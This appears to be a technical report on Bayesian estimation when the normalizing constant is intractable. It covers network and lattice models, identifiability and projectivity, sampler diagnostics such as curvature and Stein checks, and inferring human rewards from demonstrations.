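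A product of action probabilities resembles a pseudolikelihood in that both are products of small, easily normalized terms, but each action probability depends only on what has already happened. By the chain rule, multiplying these by the environment's transition probabilities gives an exact joint distribution, which sums to one. The transition probabilities cancel from the posterior if they don't depend on θ. A pseudolikelihood conditions each variable on all the others, including later ones, which is why its values for the ring add up to 1.66.

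For a robot's path, the pseudolikelihood would be the product of each position's probability given the positions before and after it. If both of those neighboring positions are to the left of an obstacle, the position between them will be too, whatever θ is. The product would therefore contain almost no information about which side the person prefers.

The per-step product is exact when the person is modeled as following the policy π_θ, but this model may differ from the Boltzmann distribution over whole trajectories. Suppose a person first turns left or right. One route continues from the left turn and ten from the right, and all eleven have the same total reward. The trajectory model gives each route probability 1/11, so the person turns left about 9% of the time. Under a policy based on the best total reward available after each turn, the person turns left 50% of the time.

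In a deterministic environment, the two models agree if the policy values a turn by the logarithm of the summed weights of all its continuations. With β = 1, this adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the value of turning right. Computing these values uses the same backward recursion that gives Z on a small grid, so the policy again requires the intractable sum in a large continuous space.

The choice of model affects the inferred reward. If people turn left half the time, the left route has the same inferred reward as each of the others under the per-step policy, but 2.3 more under the trajectory model.

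## What one network or a set of demonstrations can identify

Even with an exact sampler, the posterior can leave a parameter undetermined. How much a statistician can learn depends on three properties. A parameter is identifiable if different values always give different distributions. An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow. A family of models is projective if the same parameter value describes both a whole system and every part of it.

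Identifiability fails in a Potts model that gives each of its q colours its own preference parameter. Adding the same constant to all q parameters multiplies every configuration's weight by the same factor, so no probability changes and no data set can determine the constant. Statisticians fix it by convention. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Karmakar (2026), in *Joint Estimation in Potts Model*, set the last parameter to zero, while Stoehr describes the usual alternative of making the parameters sum to zero.

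### When a sub-network has the same parameters as the whole

Analysts often observe only part of a network, fit an ERGM to it, and interpret the parameters as those of the whole network. *Consistency under sampling of exponential random graph models* (Shalizi and Rinaldo, 2013) shows that this is legitimate only if summing the whole network's distribution over the unobserved ties gives the same model, with the same θ, for the observed part.

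Suppose one more person joins a network y. The new ties raise the statistics by some increment δ, and v(δ | y) counts the ways of producing that increment. Summing over the new ties gives y the weight

exp(θ·s(y)) × Σ_δ v(δ | y) exp(θ·δ).

If v(δ | y) is the same for every y, the second factor is a constant and cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Conversely, if that factor is the same for every y at every θ, the counts v(δ | y) must also be the same for every y, because two sums of exponentials that agree at every θ have the same coefficients. An ERGM is therefore projective if and only if the possible increments, and the number of ways to produce each, don't depend on the existing network. Shalizi and Rinaldo call this property separable increments.

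A model with only an edge count meets this condition, because a newcomer to a group of n people can form k ties in the same number of ways whatever ties the others have. A model with a triangle count does not, because a newcomer can complete a triangle only with two people who already have a tie. For example, with three people, an edge coefficient of 0 and a triangle coefficient of ln 9, seven of the eight possible networks have weight 1 and the complete network has weight 9, so any given pair has a tie with probability 12/16 = 0.75. With only two people, no triangle is possible, so the same coefficients give a tie probability of 0.5.

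The theorem covers other discrete exponential families too. An Ising chain with two free ends passes, since a new site at the end either matches its neighbour or differs from it, in one way each. Joining the ends into a ring breaks the property. At θ = 0.5, two neighbours match with probability 0.731 in a chain of any length but 0.768 in the ring of four, where a second path also links them. (Shalizi and Rinaldo's formula for the chain, e^θ/(1 + e^θ), would give 0.622. It is correct for a statistic that counts matches, but they use the ±1 coding.)

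In *Exponential-Family Models of Random Graphs*, Schweinberger, Krivitsky and colleagues (2017) reject the conclusion, which some statisticians drew from the theorem, that nobody can estimate a non-projective ERGM consistently. They argue that projectivity is an implausible requirement, since three guests at a 30-person party may not interact as they would if they were alone. They add that the correct likelihood for a sub-network sums over the unobserved ties, which is possible whether or not the model is projective. In the three-person example, this sum gives a pair a tie with probability (3 + e^θ)/(7 + e^θ), where θ is the triangle coefficient. If an analyst observes one pair from each of many such groups, knows that the edge coefficient is 0, and finds that 75% of the pairs have ties, this likelihood gives θ = ln 9. Treating each pair as a complete two-person network would instead give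 an edge coefficient of ln 3 and no estimate of θ.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Shalizi and Rinaldo also recommend treating the unobserved part as missing data. They prove that projectivity and a log Z that grows in proportion to the size of the system are together enough for consistency. *A note on the role of projectivity in likelihood-based inference* (Schweinberger, Krivitsky and Butts, 2017) gives a model that shows projectivity isn't necessary. Ties are independent with log odds θ − log n, so the average number of ties per person approaches e^θ as the network grows. With θ = ln 5, people average about five ties each in a town of a thousand or a city of a million. The probability of a tie depends on n, so the model isn't projective, but the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is consistent.

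### Estimating an Ising model from one lattice

Spatial statisticians usually have a single lattice, so getting more data means observing a larger lattice, and the observations are all dependent. The information about θ in one data set is the second derivative of log Z(θ), which equals the variance of s(y).

Dividing the interaction by d, the number of neighbours each site has, makes lattices with different d comparable. The statistic is then Σ y_i y_j / d over neighbouring pairs. At θ = 0 its variance is n/(2d), so the standard error of an estimate of θ is about √(2d/n). With 10,000 sites, that is 0.028 for four neighbours and 0.14 for 100. If every site interacts with every other, d is nearly n and the standard error stays at about 1.4 however large n becomes.

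This last case is the Curie–Weiss model. Its only statistic is S = Σ y_i / √n, which is approximately normal with variance 1 when θ = 0. The model weights each configuration in proportion to exp(θS²/2), so for θ below 1, S is approximately normal with variance 1/(1 − θ). Estimating θ therefore means estimating a variance from one observation. Deciding between θ = 0 and θ = 0.5, for example, means deciding between variances of 1 and 2. If the two values are equally probable beforehand, the best possible test is wrong about 42% of the time, even with a billion sites. The two values are identifiable because they give different distributions, but no estimator is consistent.

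Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2015) prove a general version in terms of the normalizing function in *Inference in Ising Models*. If Z(θ)/Z(0) stays bounded as n grows, no estimator can be consistent for parameters between 0 and θ. In the Curie–Weiss model, Z(0.5)/Z(0) tends to about 1.10. On an ordinary lattice, log[Z(θ)/Z(0)] grows in proportion to n, and the pseudolikelihood estimate has an error of order 1/√n for every positive θ. In the Curie–Weiss model, θ can also be estimated when it is above 1, because most sites then take the same value and the size of the majority depends on θ.

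Estimating two parameters at once is harder. Let α be the parameter that multiplies Σ y_i. In the Curie–Weiss model with α > 0, a site in a large system responds only to the average t of all the sites, which settles where

t = tanh(θt + α).

Many pairs (θ, α) have the same solution t. For example, t is about 0.3 both when θ = 0.5 and α = 0.16 and when θ = 0.2 and α = 0.25, so 65% of the sites are +1 in either case. Ghosal and Mukherjee (2018), in *Joint estimation of parameters in Ising model*, prove that no estimator can reliably distinguish such pairs when the interactions form a dense Erdős–Rényi graph, which includes the complete graph as a special case. They show that any event whose probability goes to zero under one of these models also has probability going to zero when the sites are independent with a suitable bias, which is the same for both pairs. A consistent estimator would therefore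 have to converge to both pairs at once on those independent sites, which is impossible.

Unequal numbers of neighbours remove the ambiguity. Sites with many neighbours tend more strongly toward the majority than sites with few, so comparing the two groups identifies θ, and α then follows from the overall balance. The table gives the results for positive θ.

| Interactions | θ, if α is known to be 0 | θ, if α is known and not 0 | θ and α together, α not 0 |
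|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded number of neighbours, as on a lattice | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Dense graph, unequal numbers of neighbours | Only above a threshold | Consistent | Consistent |
| Dense Erdős–Rényi or complete graph | Only above a threshold | Consistent | No consistent estimator |

Ghosal and Mukherjee conjecture that estimation at rate 1/√n is also impossible on other regular graphs where each node's number of neighbours grows without limit. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the two-parameter results to Potts models with any number of colours, and they also give a dense, nearly regular example in which no consistent estimator exists. Interactions of mixed sign can help estimation. Mukherjee and colleagues cite *Joint parameter estimations for spin glasses* (2024) for a proof that joint estimation is possible in spin glasses.

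Dense network models have a similar ambiguity. In the edge and two-star model of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the coefficients (−0.424, 0) and (−0.724, 0.5) both produce large networks of density 0.3. Shalizi and Rinaldo suggest that such models may have consistent estimates despite not being projective, since log Z grows in proportion to n(n − 1). But their argument applies only if the limiting averages of the statistics determine the parameters, and these two pairs have the same limits. Finer features, such as how much the number of ties varies from person to person, may still distinguish the two pairs.

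With this kind of ambiguity, the posterior never narrows to a point. In the Curie–Weiss model, it concentrates near a curve of (θ, α) pairs, and its spread along that curve continues to depend on the prior. Longer simulation won't narrow this spread, because it correctly describes what one data set shows.

### Demonstrations, corrections and restricted choices

Independent demonstrations avoid the single-lattice problem. Schweinberger and colleagues treat 108 brain networks on the same 56 regions as separate draws from one distribution. K demonstrations of the same task are also replications if the person's reward and available options stay the same and no demonstration influences another. As K grows, the average feature totals approach their expected values. For a linear reward with known β, those expected values determine θ unless some combination of the features has the same total on every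 trajectory. As Schweinberger and colleagues point out for networks, consistency under replication doesn't require projectivity.

Successive corrections by one person may carry much less information than the same number of independent corrections. Suppose θ determines the average of some feature total, and the totals of consecutive corrections have a correlation of 0.9, which decays geometrically over longer gaps. Then 100 corrections give about as much information about that average as 100 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 5 independent ones. In a user study, Hoegerman and Losey inferred rewards more accurately when they modeled corrections as dependent.

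The joint model is generally not projective, because it gives more probability to early corrections that good later ones can easily follow. If it describes ten corrections, fitting a five-correction version to the first five gives a biased estimate. The step-by-step model does not have this problem, because its first five factors are the same however many corrections follow. Recording several separate sessions would provide replications under either model.

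Restricting a person's options is harmless under the Boltzmann model. For any subset S of the possible behaviours,

P(ξ | ξ is in S, θ) = exp(β·R(ξ, θ)) / Σ exp(β·R(ξ′, θ)), summing over ξ′ in S.

If three routes have weights 1, 2 and 5 and roadworks close the third, the model gives the other two probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. It predicts the same split among people who had all three routes available and didn't take the third. A reward inferred from a short list of options therefore applies to a longer list without adjustment. This follows from the model's assumptions, which are wrong for people whose preference between two routes changes when a third becomes available.

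Observing only part of a network or trajectory differs from restricting a choice because it requires summing over everything unobserved.

### Trajectories that stop early

Suppose a camera records only the first part of each demonstration. Split the trajectory into a recorded part a, which ends in state x, and an unrecorded continuation b. The reward adds up over steps and the environment is deterministic, so R(ξ, θ) = R(a, θ) + R(b, θ). Summing the trajectory's probability over all continuations from x gives

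P(a | θ) = exp(β·R(a, θ)) × Σ_b exp(β·R(b, θ)) / Z(θ) = exp(β·[R(a, θ) + V_θ(x)]) / Z(θ),

where V_θ(x) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β·R(b, θ)).

V_θ(x), the soft value of state x, is the same quantity that makes a per-step policy agree with the trajectory model. It approaches the reward of the best continuation as β grows. A person who chooses among whole trajectories accounts for this future value from the first step, but an analyst who fits exp(β·R(a, θ)), normalized over only the recorded parts, omits it.

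The resulting bias can reverse the sign of a preference. Suppose a person walking around a field incurs a penalty θ for each metre of mud. The left path starts with one metre of mud and is dry afterwards. The right path starts dry and later crosses three metres of mud. With β = 1 and θ = 1, the person goes left with probability e^(−1)/(e^(−1) + e^(−3)) = 0.881. If the recording stops before the mud on the right, the truncated model counts no mud on that path and gives the left path probability e^(−θ)/(e^(−θ) + 1). Matching 0.881 then requires θ = −2, so the person appears to enjoy mud. Collecting more recordings that stop at the same point makes the model more certain of this wrong estimate.

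Truncation is harmless if V_θ(x) is the same for every state x where the recording can stop. By the argument behind Shalizi and Rinaldo's theorem, for a linear reward on a finite set of trajectories, this holds at every θ only if, for any given feature total, all those states have the same number of continuations with that total. On an unbounded grid, a reward that depends only on the directions of the moves meets this condition. A reward for reaching a goal or avoiding an obstacle generally doesn't, because some states are closer to the goal or obstacle than others.

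One remedy is to compare a recorded part only with alternatives that end in the same state. The soft value then cancels, but this leaves nothing to compare in the mud example, where the two paths end in different places. Another remedy is to treat the continuation as missing data. At each θ, the sampler draws a continuation from the model given x, then applies the exchange algorithm to the completed trajectory. Hoegerman and Losey note that their sampler also works with single state–action pairs if Q values replace R, though agreeing with the trajectory model again requires soft values.

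### What no amount of data fixes

With a linear reward, the Boltzmann likelihood depends on the rationality parameter β and the reward weights θ only through their product. A person with β = 4 and a reward weight of 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and a weight of 4, so demonstrations can't distinguish someone who carefully pursues a mild preference from someone who carelessly pursues a strong one. Hoegerman and Losey have the designer set β in advance. Fixing the length of θ at one instead would make β estimable. Adding a second kind of behaviour, such as pairwise comparisons, with its own rationality parameter identifies the ratio of the two rationality parameters but leaves the overall scale free.

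In the reward-inference method of Beigi and colleagues, the KL penalty coefficient β appears in the assumed relation between the aligned and original language models but not in the classifier that learns the reward, so the classifier learns R/β. Training a new model on this reward recovers the aligned model only if the new KL penalty coefficient is 1. If the original coefficient was 0.1, reusing it would make the new model favour high rewards ten times too strongly.

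The role of β also depends on the normalizer. In inverse reward design, with the original integral over proxies, doubling β while halving the true weights w leaves the likelihood unchanged. The substitute normalizer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives a log-likelihood of β·[w·φ̃ − log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]. Its peak in w doesn't move with β, so β affects only how sharply the likelihood peaks, as the number of demonstrations would.

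Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine rewards only up to a constant for that prompt. They can show which of two medical answers is better, but not whether a typical medical answer is worth more than an excellent answer to a trivia question. That requires comparisons across prompts or scores on a common scale. The same constant drops out of Beigi and colleagues' classifier. They acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy, and aim only to explain how alignment changed the model. The ambiguity is harmless when training a policy, because adding a constant for each prompt doesn't change the optimal response probabilities. But it matters when averaging rewards over different prompts or rejecting responses below a fixed score.

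Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that inverse reward design can't detect a fixed vector φ₀ added to the feature totals of every trajectory in the training environment. For any proxy v, the shift changes every trajectory's reward by the same amount, so the robot behaves as before and φ̃(v) becomes φ̃(v) + φ₀. The factor exp(β·w·φ₀) then appears in both the numerator and Z(w), and cancels. With a sampled version of Z(w), it cancels only if every term is an exponential, and the formula printed in their paper omits the exponential from one term.

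The shift has to add the same total to every trajectory. A fixed penalty at each time step doesn't do this if some routes take longer than others, so it makes short routes more attractive.

The proposition also extends the lava example to training environments that contain lava. If every route crosses exactly three lava cells, lava changes every route's reward by the same amount, so the weight on lava stays at its prior. More proxy rewards written for the same environment wouldn't help, but an environment in which some routes cross more lava than others could.

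## Checking the sampler and checking the model

Posterior samples can mislead if the sampler draws from a distribution other than the stated posterior, or if the stated model describes the data badly. These problems need separate checks, because an exact sampler can run smoothly even when the model is wrong.

### Healthy chains with the wrong long-run distribution

Analysts usually judge an MCMC run by its trace plot, which shows the sampled values in order, and by its effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally precisely. Both indicate how well the chain explores its long-run distribution, but not whether that distribution matches the posterior.

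An inexact sampler can give more precise estimates than an exact one and still be wrong. When all four sites in the ring match, double MH with one inner update gives θ = 0.5 a probability of 0.638 instead of the correct 0.814. Yet 10,000 steps estimate this wrong probability as precisely as 36,000 independent draws would, while 10,000 steps of exact exchange match only 16,000 draws. (Both figures exceed 10,000 because each chain always proposes switching θ, so successive errors partly cancel.) The double MH chain switches often because its short inner chain keeps the acceptance ratio close to the prior ratio.

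*Measuring Sample Quality in Algorithms for Intractable Normalizing Function Problems* (Kang, Hughes and Haran, 2021) reports the same result for double MH on a 30 by 30 Ising lattice simulated at θ = 0.2. Effective sample size was highest with a single inner sweep. That sampler had the right median, 0.19, but put 9% of its draws in each tail where exact exchange put 5%. For a roughly normal posterior, this makes the standard deviation about 23% too large. With four sweeps the tails were correct.

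In another of their examples, the center of the posterior was wrong too. They modeled the number of takeover bids that 126 US firms received, using a distribution whose normalizing constant is an infinite sum, and cut the sum off early. The earliest cutoff they tried gave the highest effective sample size, but it also gave one coefficient a posterior median of 0.45 instead of 0.31.

### The curvature diagnostic

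Kang and colleagues test the samples against a property that every smooth posterior has. Write π(θ) for the posterior density of a single parameter and u(θ) for the slope of log π. Then π′ = uπ, and differentiating again gives π″ = (u² + u′)π. The posterior average of u² + u′ is therefore

∫ π″(θ) dθ = 0,

provided the density flattens out at both ends of its range. This is Bartlett's second identity. In a lattice or network model with a flat prior, u is s(y) − E_θ[s(Y)] and u′ is −Var_θ[s(Y)], so the quantity to average is

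d(θ) = (s(y) − E_θ[s(Y)])² − Var_θ[s(Y)].

If the samples come from the correct posterior, the squared difference between the observed statistic and its mean under the model must equal, on average, the statistic's variance under the model. The average of d, the squared difference minus the variance, is positive when the samples are too spread out and negative when they are too concentrated.

The mean and variance of s(Y) are themselves intractable, so the program estimates them by simulation, which is why the method is called the approximate curvature diagnostic:

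1. At each sampled θ, simulate many data sets and use them to estimate d(θ).
2. Average d over the n posterior samples to get d̄.
3. Estimate V, the variance of d, with an allowance for correlation between successive samples.
4. Compute the score n·d̄²/V.

If the samples follow the posterior, √n·d̄/√V is approximately standard normal, so its square, the score, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Kang and colleagues reject the samples if the score exceeds 6.63, the 99th percentile. With p parameters, d is a vector of the p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries of a matrix, V is their covariance matrix, and the score is n·d̄ᵀV⁻¹d̄. The threshold is then 11.34 for two parameters and 82.29 for ten.

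The score is a test result and doesn't measure the size of the error. If the posterior is normal and the samples are 1% too spread out, 1,000 independent draws would usually pass and 100,000 would usually fail. Haran and colleagues also point out that no existing method gives the error in a particular quantity, such as a tail probability, for an inexact sampler of this kind.

Kang and colleagues warn that the diagnostic can miss errors if the first two moments of the samples are right. It can also miss an error in the mean. For example, if the posterior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then d(θ) = θ² − 1. This also averages to zero over samples with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Checking that u averages to zero, which is Bartlett's first identity, would catch this error with almost no extra computation, since the program has already estimated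 u.

Exact samples can also fail this check if the prior cuts off the posterior where its density is still steep. For example, the density e^(−θ) for θ > 0 has u² + u′ = 1 everywhere, so the average of u² + u′ is 1 instead of zero. An analyst who uses a uniform prior should check that the samples stay well inside its limits.

### The kernel Stein discrepancy

Bartlett's identities are special cases of a more general one. For any smooth function g that doesn't grow too fast, u·g + g′ has posterior average zero, because (u·g + g′)π is the derivative of g·π. Setting g = 1 gives the first identity and g = u gives the second.

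A Stein discrepancy is the largest average of u·g + g′ that the samples produce over a whole family of functions g. Kang and colleagues adapt a version by Gorham and Mackey that builds the family from a kernel, k(θ, θ′) = 1/√(1 + (θ − θ′)²). No search over functions is needed. With one parameter, the squared discrepancy is the average over pairs of samples of

u(θ)u(θ′)k + u(θ)·∂k/∂θ′ + u(θ′)·∂k/∂θ + ∂²k/∂θ∂θ′.

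Under conditions on the posterior's tails, the Stein discrepancy goes to zero only if the samples converge to the posterior, so matching a few moments isn't enough to pass. The check needs nearly independent samples, so on the Ising lattice Kang and colleagues kept every 20th draw. They set the threshold by resampling. Double MH passed the Stein check with three or more sweeps but needed at least four to pass the curvature check.

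Either check can take much longer than the sampler. Kang and colleagues simulated 200,000 data sets at every distinct sampled θ. Even with parallel computing, the curvature check took 5.1 hours for the lattice and 60 hours for a 30-person network, and the Stein check took 1.3 and 5.6 hours. Haran and colleagues report substantially speeding up this step by reweighting simulations instead of drawing new ones at every θ.

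### A Potts lattice, a marriage network and 78 parameters

Haran and colleagues used the curvature diagnostic to compare very different algorithms on two data sets. The first was a simulated 30 by 30 Potts lattice with four colours and θ = ln 3, the value at which an infinite lattice of this kind has its phase transition. The second was the network of 20 marriage ties among 16 Florentine families, which is separate from the network of business ties. They modelled it with two parameters, one for edges and one for geometrically weighted shared partners.

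Two of the methods they tested have not appeared earlier in this report. Approximate Bayesian computation accepts a proposed θ only if data simulated at θ fall within a tolerance ε of the real data. An emulator estimates the likelihood at a set of parameter values before sampling and interpolates between those estimates.

| Data | Method | Settings that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Potts lattice (threshold 6.63) | Double MH | 100 or more inner updates |
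| | Approximate Bayesian computation | ε of 12, 13 or 14 |
| | Emulator | 20 or more parameter values |
| Marriage network (threshold 11.34) | Double MH | 3 or more inner updates |
| | Adaptive estimation of Z | 200 or more parameter values |
| | Approximate Bayesian computation | None |
| | Variational fit | None (score 956.31) |

The Potts lattice needed about 100 inner updates, even though each one used the Swendsen–Wang method, which recolours whole clusters of sites at once. In the marriage network, three ordinary sweeps were enough, and the run took 1.6 minutes. The number of inner updates that works for one data set therefore doesn't indicate how many another will need. Among the methods that passed on the lattice, the emulator was fastest, at 2.4 minutes.

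The variational method fits a normal distribution to the posterior by optimization. Haran and colleagues tuned it carefully, but the fit still didn't capture the relationship between the two parameters. Its score of 956 is far above the threshold partly because they drew 100,000 independent samples from the fit. The excess over the expected score grows in proportion to the number of samples, so 1,000 samples from the same fit would have scored around 12, barely above the threshold.

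The third data set contained 316 people's answers to 12 questions about whether they would want to curse, scold or shout in frustrating situations, such as missing a train. The model had 78 parameters, 12 for the questions and 66 for pairs of questions, so d has 3,081 entries and the diagnostic requires their 3,081 by 3,081 covariance matrix. Estimating it would have taken very long runs and too much memory, so Haran and colleagues instead used a rule from earlier simulations and set the inner length to ten times the number of respondents. A partial check would take less computation. Each of the 78 slopes must average zero on its own, and testing them together requires only a 78 by 78 matrix, though this test could miss samples with the right centre but the wrong spread.

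### Comparing simulated networks with the real one

If the samples pass, the analyst can check whether the model resembles the data. Network researchers usually do this by simulating networks from the fitted model and comparing them with the observed network on features the model did not use. A tutorial by Krivitsky, Morris and colleagues, *Exponential Random Graph Models (ERGMs) using statnet*, compares how many ties each person has, how many partners each tied pair shares, and how many steps separate each pair.

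Their main example is again the Florentine marriage network, with one parameter for edges and one for the wealth of the two families.

| Feature | Observed | Simulated average | Simulated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage ties (in the model) | 20 | 20.1 | 13 to 37 |
| Families with exactly three ties | 6 | 3.4 | 0 to 7 |
| Ties with one shared partner | 7 | 5.5 | 0 to 15 |
| Pairs of families with no path between them | 15 | 19.8 | 0 to 65 |

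The first row shows only that the fitting worked, because maximum likelihood matches that average by design. The other rows test the model, and it passes. But with 16 families, the ranges are so wide that many other models would pass too.

A larger network gives a stricter test. Krivitsky and colleagues fit an edges-only model to a school friendship network and conclude that it misses the network's structure. That is plausible, but a warning in their printed output shows that the simulation used a coefficient of 0 instead of the fitted value. Every pair of students then had a tie with probability one half, so the plotted mismatch is weak evidence against the fitted model.

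The Bayesian version includes uncertainty about θ. For a 20-node network shaped like a molecule, Caimo and Friel drew 100 parameter values from the posterior and simulated one network at each. The real network looked like a plausible member of the set. The sampler check should come before this test, because a sampler that spreads its draws too widely makes the simulated networks vary more and the test easier to pass. The comparison also relies on simulations that can reach every typical kind of network, and a degenerate model may fail before the analyst can make the comparison.

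### Checking an inferred reward

The curvature diagnostic carries over directly to a linear reward with a few features. With K independent demonstrations, a flat prior and one feature, the quantity to average is proportional to

(Σ Φ(ξ_i) − K·E_θ[Φ(ξ)])² − K·Var_θ[Φ(ξ)].

Five features give 15 distinct entries, which is manageable, but a neural network with a million weights gives about 5 × 10^11, too many for the full check to be feasible. The Stein discrepancy avoids the large covariance matrix but still needs an accurate slope at every sampled set of weights.

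Both checks also depend on a program that simulates behaviour correctly at each θ. If that program fails in the same way as the inner chain, the checks will pass a wrong answer. In the obstacle example, if the demonstrations and all the simulated paths go left, the sampler returns the prior. The diagnostic's estimates of slope and curvature then come from the prior alone, so the samples pass. Starting the diagnostic's simulations on both sides of the obstacle would at least show that the results depend on the starting side.

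A sampler can score perfectly even if people are not Boltzmann-rational. The derivation of Bartlett's identity used only the shape of the posterior, so the identity also holds for the posterior of a false model. Testing the human model requires comparing simulated behaviour with real behaviour, preferably behaviour not used in the fit.

The comparison should use features outside the reward, as in network analysis. Suppose a person passes the obstacle on the left in all 50 morning trials and in 20 of 50 evening trials. A reward with a single feature for passing on the left fits the overall rate of 70% exactly. But under the fitted model, the probability of passing on the left in all 50 morning trials is about 2 × 10^(−8), so the model is missing something that varies with the time of day.

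Held-out behaviour should also come from new situations. In the muddy field example, the left path starts with one metre of mud and the right path has three metres later on. If the walker considers only the first few metres of each path, then with β = 1 and a penalty of 1 per metre, the walker goes left with probability e^(−1)/(e^(−1) + 1) = 0.269. A model that assumes foresight can match this only with a penalty of −0.5, which treats mud as a reward. It then gives the correct probabilities for further walks across the same field. But on a field where the left path starts with two metres of mud and the right path is dry, it predicts that the walker will go left 73% of the time, when the true figure is 12%.

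### How much harm a wrong human model does

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this kind of harm without sampler error by computing every posterior exactly. They simulated biased people in 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and 64 candidate rewards. The biases included short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. Assuming Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Assuming the right type of bias often gave much better results, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

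A correctly modeled bias can even help inference. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards. The average log loss (the negative log of the probability given to the true reward) was 0.690 for these drivers, compared with 1.383 for the seven-step drivers and ln 4 = 1.386 for random guessing. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so these results show how a given bias would affect inference, not how common it is.

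Small errors in the human model are harder to judge. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small one can cause a very large error in the reward when actions are continuous. Their construction changes the person's action probabilities only at the exact actions in the data set. These take up almost none of the action space, so the overall difference between the true and assumed models stays tiny. They consider such a person unlikely, and prove a reassuring result under a stronger assumption. If the log probability of each action curves downward in θ with curvature at least c, then

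expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour.

The constant can be large. For a single choice of left or right with θ between −5 and 5, c is about 0.0066, so a divergence of only 0.01 allows an error of up to 1.7 in θ. Their experimental results were better than this worst case. They trained a policy to imitate ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, most of whom failed to allow properly for gravity. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play toward this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. Each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, so the result may not extend to complex rewards.

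A wrong rationality parameter is sometimes harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it only rescales the inferred reward, as long as the rescaled reward stays within the range the method allows. If the size of the reward is fixed in advance, rescaling can't compensate for the error. Suppose left is better than right by 1 or worse by 1, with equal prior probability, and a person with rationality parameter β = 1 chooses once. The average log loss is 0.58 if the program assumes the correct β and 0.69 if it keeps the prior. Assuming β = 0.2 gives 0.65, still slightly better than the prior. Assuming β = 5 gives 1.35, because the program treats the person's frequent mistakes as nearly conclusive evidence.

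*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in grid worlds. It paired demonstrators at four levels of rationality with each of four assumed values of β, and slightly underestimating β appeared safer than overestimating it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a different β for each comparison, lower where a person's judgement is likely to be unreliable. This reduces the influence of biased answers but doesn't correct their direction.

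No choice of β helps if people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses, in which people prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%. No set of rewards can produce this cycle. Averaged over pairs, the log odds favour a and b over c and d, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives a and b a lower average reward than c and d. Even with an exact sampler, more data would only concentrate the posterior around this fit.

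The analyst can also be wrong about which options the person had, and Z(θ) then contains the wrong terms. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who cannot judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that counts the cheaper product among the shopper's real options will infer a taste for flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst available option under the true reward, and the robot updates strongly toward the opposite reward.

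## Experiments on inferring rewards with an intractable constant

Hoegerman and Losey tested double MH on reward inference, first with simulated people and then with ten users who physically corrected a robot arm. They compared it with three approximations of Z(θ) from earlier robotics work.

### Ignoring, sampling and maximizing

The simplest approximation ignores the normalizer by setting Z(θ) = 1. The sampling method draws N trajectories uniformly at random and averages exp(β·R(ξ, θ)) over them, which estimates Z(θ) up to a constant factor that cancels. The maximum method replaces Z(θ) with the largest value of exp(β·R(ξ, θ)) over all trajectories.

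Hoegerman and Losey prove four propositions about these methods. Two are the results on when Z can be ignored. Another is that the error of the maximum method goes to zero as β grows, and the last is that, in the same limit, the maximum method is at least as accurate as sampling with a fixed N.

Their cup example is a good test of the maximum method because Z is easy to compute. The table gives the posterior probability that the person wants the cup horizontal.

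| Demonstrated angle | β | Exact | Z ignored | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.950 | 0.031 | 0.828 |
| 0° | 25 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 15° | 1 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 0.500 |
| 15° | 25 | 0.833 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

The maximum method does far better than ignoring Z, but at 15° its error doesn't shrink as β grows. The "horizontal" reward falls off five times as fast around its best angle as the "vertical" reward does, so its peak is five times narrower. The maximum accounts for the peak's height but not its width. Laplace's approximation, which Hoegerman and Losey cite as a justification for the method, includes both. Their proof misses the width because it replaces the integral with a fixed, finite number of alternative trajectories.

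In the cup example this matters only near 15°, since at other angles a large β makes the evidence overwhelming either way. It matters more when two rewards share the same best trajectory. Suppose a person stops a robot s metres from a target, and the penalty per metre is either 1 or 5, with equal prior probability. The largest weight is 1 under both penalties, so the maximum method is the same as ignoring Z and never makes the penalty of 5 more probable than the penalty of 1. A person with the penalty of 5 stops 1/(5β) metres away on average. At that distance, the exact posterior gives the penalty of 5 a probability of 0.69 and the maximum method gives it 0.31, for every β.

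Sampling can be inaccurate at large β because the samples can miss the narrow range of angles that holds most of the weight. At β = 25, most of the weight for "horizontal" lies within about 0.008 radians of the best angle, and ten uniform samples have only a 5% chance of including an angle that close. Hoegerman and Losey repeated the cup example 100 times with ten samples and found that sampling was more accurate at low β and the maximum was more accurate at high β. Taking more samples would fix the sampling method at any given β, but there is no comparable fix for the maximum.

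### One simulated trajectory for several demonstrations

The inner chain in Hoegerman and Losey's algorithm starts at a randomly chosen demonstration and returns its last state ξ′. For K independent demonstrations and symmetric proposals, the printed acceptance ratio is

a = [p(θ′)/p(θ)] × exp(β Σ [R(ξ_i, θ′) − R(ξ_i, θ)]) × exp(Kβ·[R(ξ′, θ) − R(ξ′, θ′)]).

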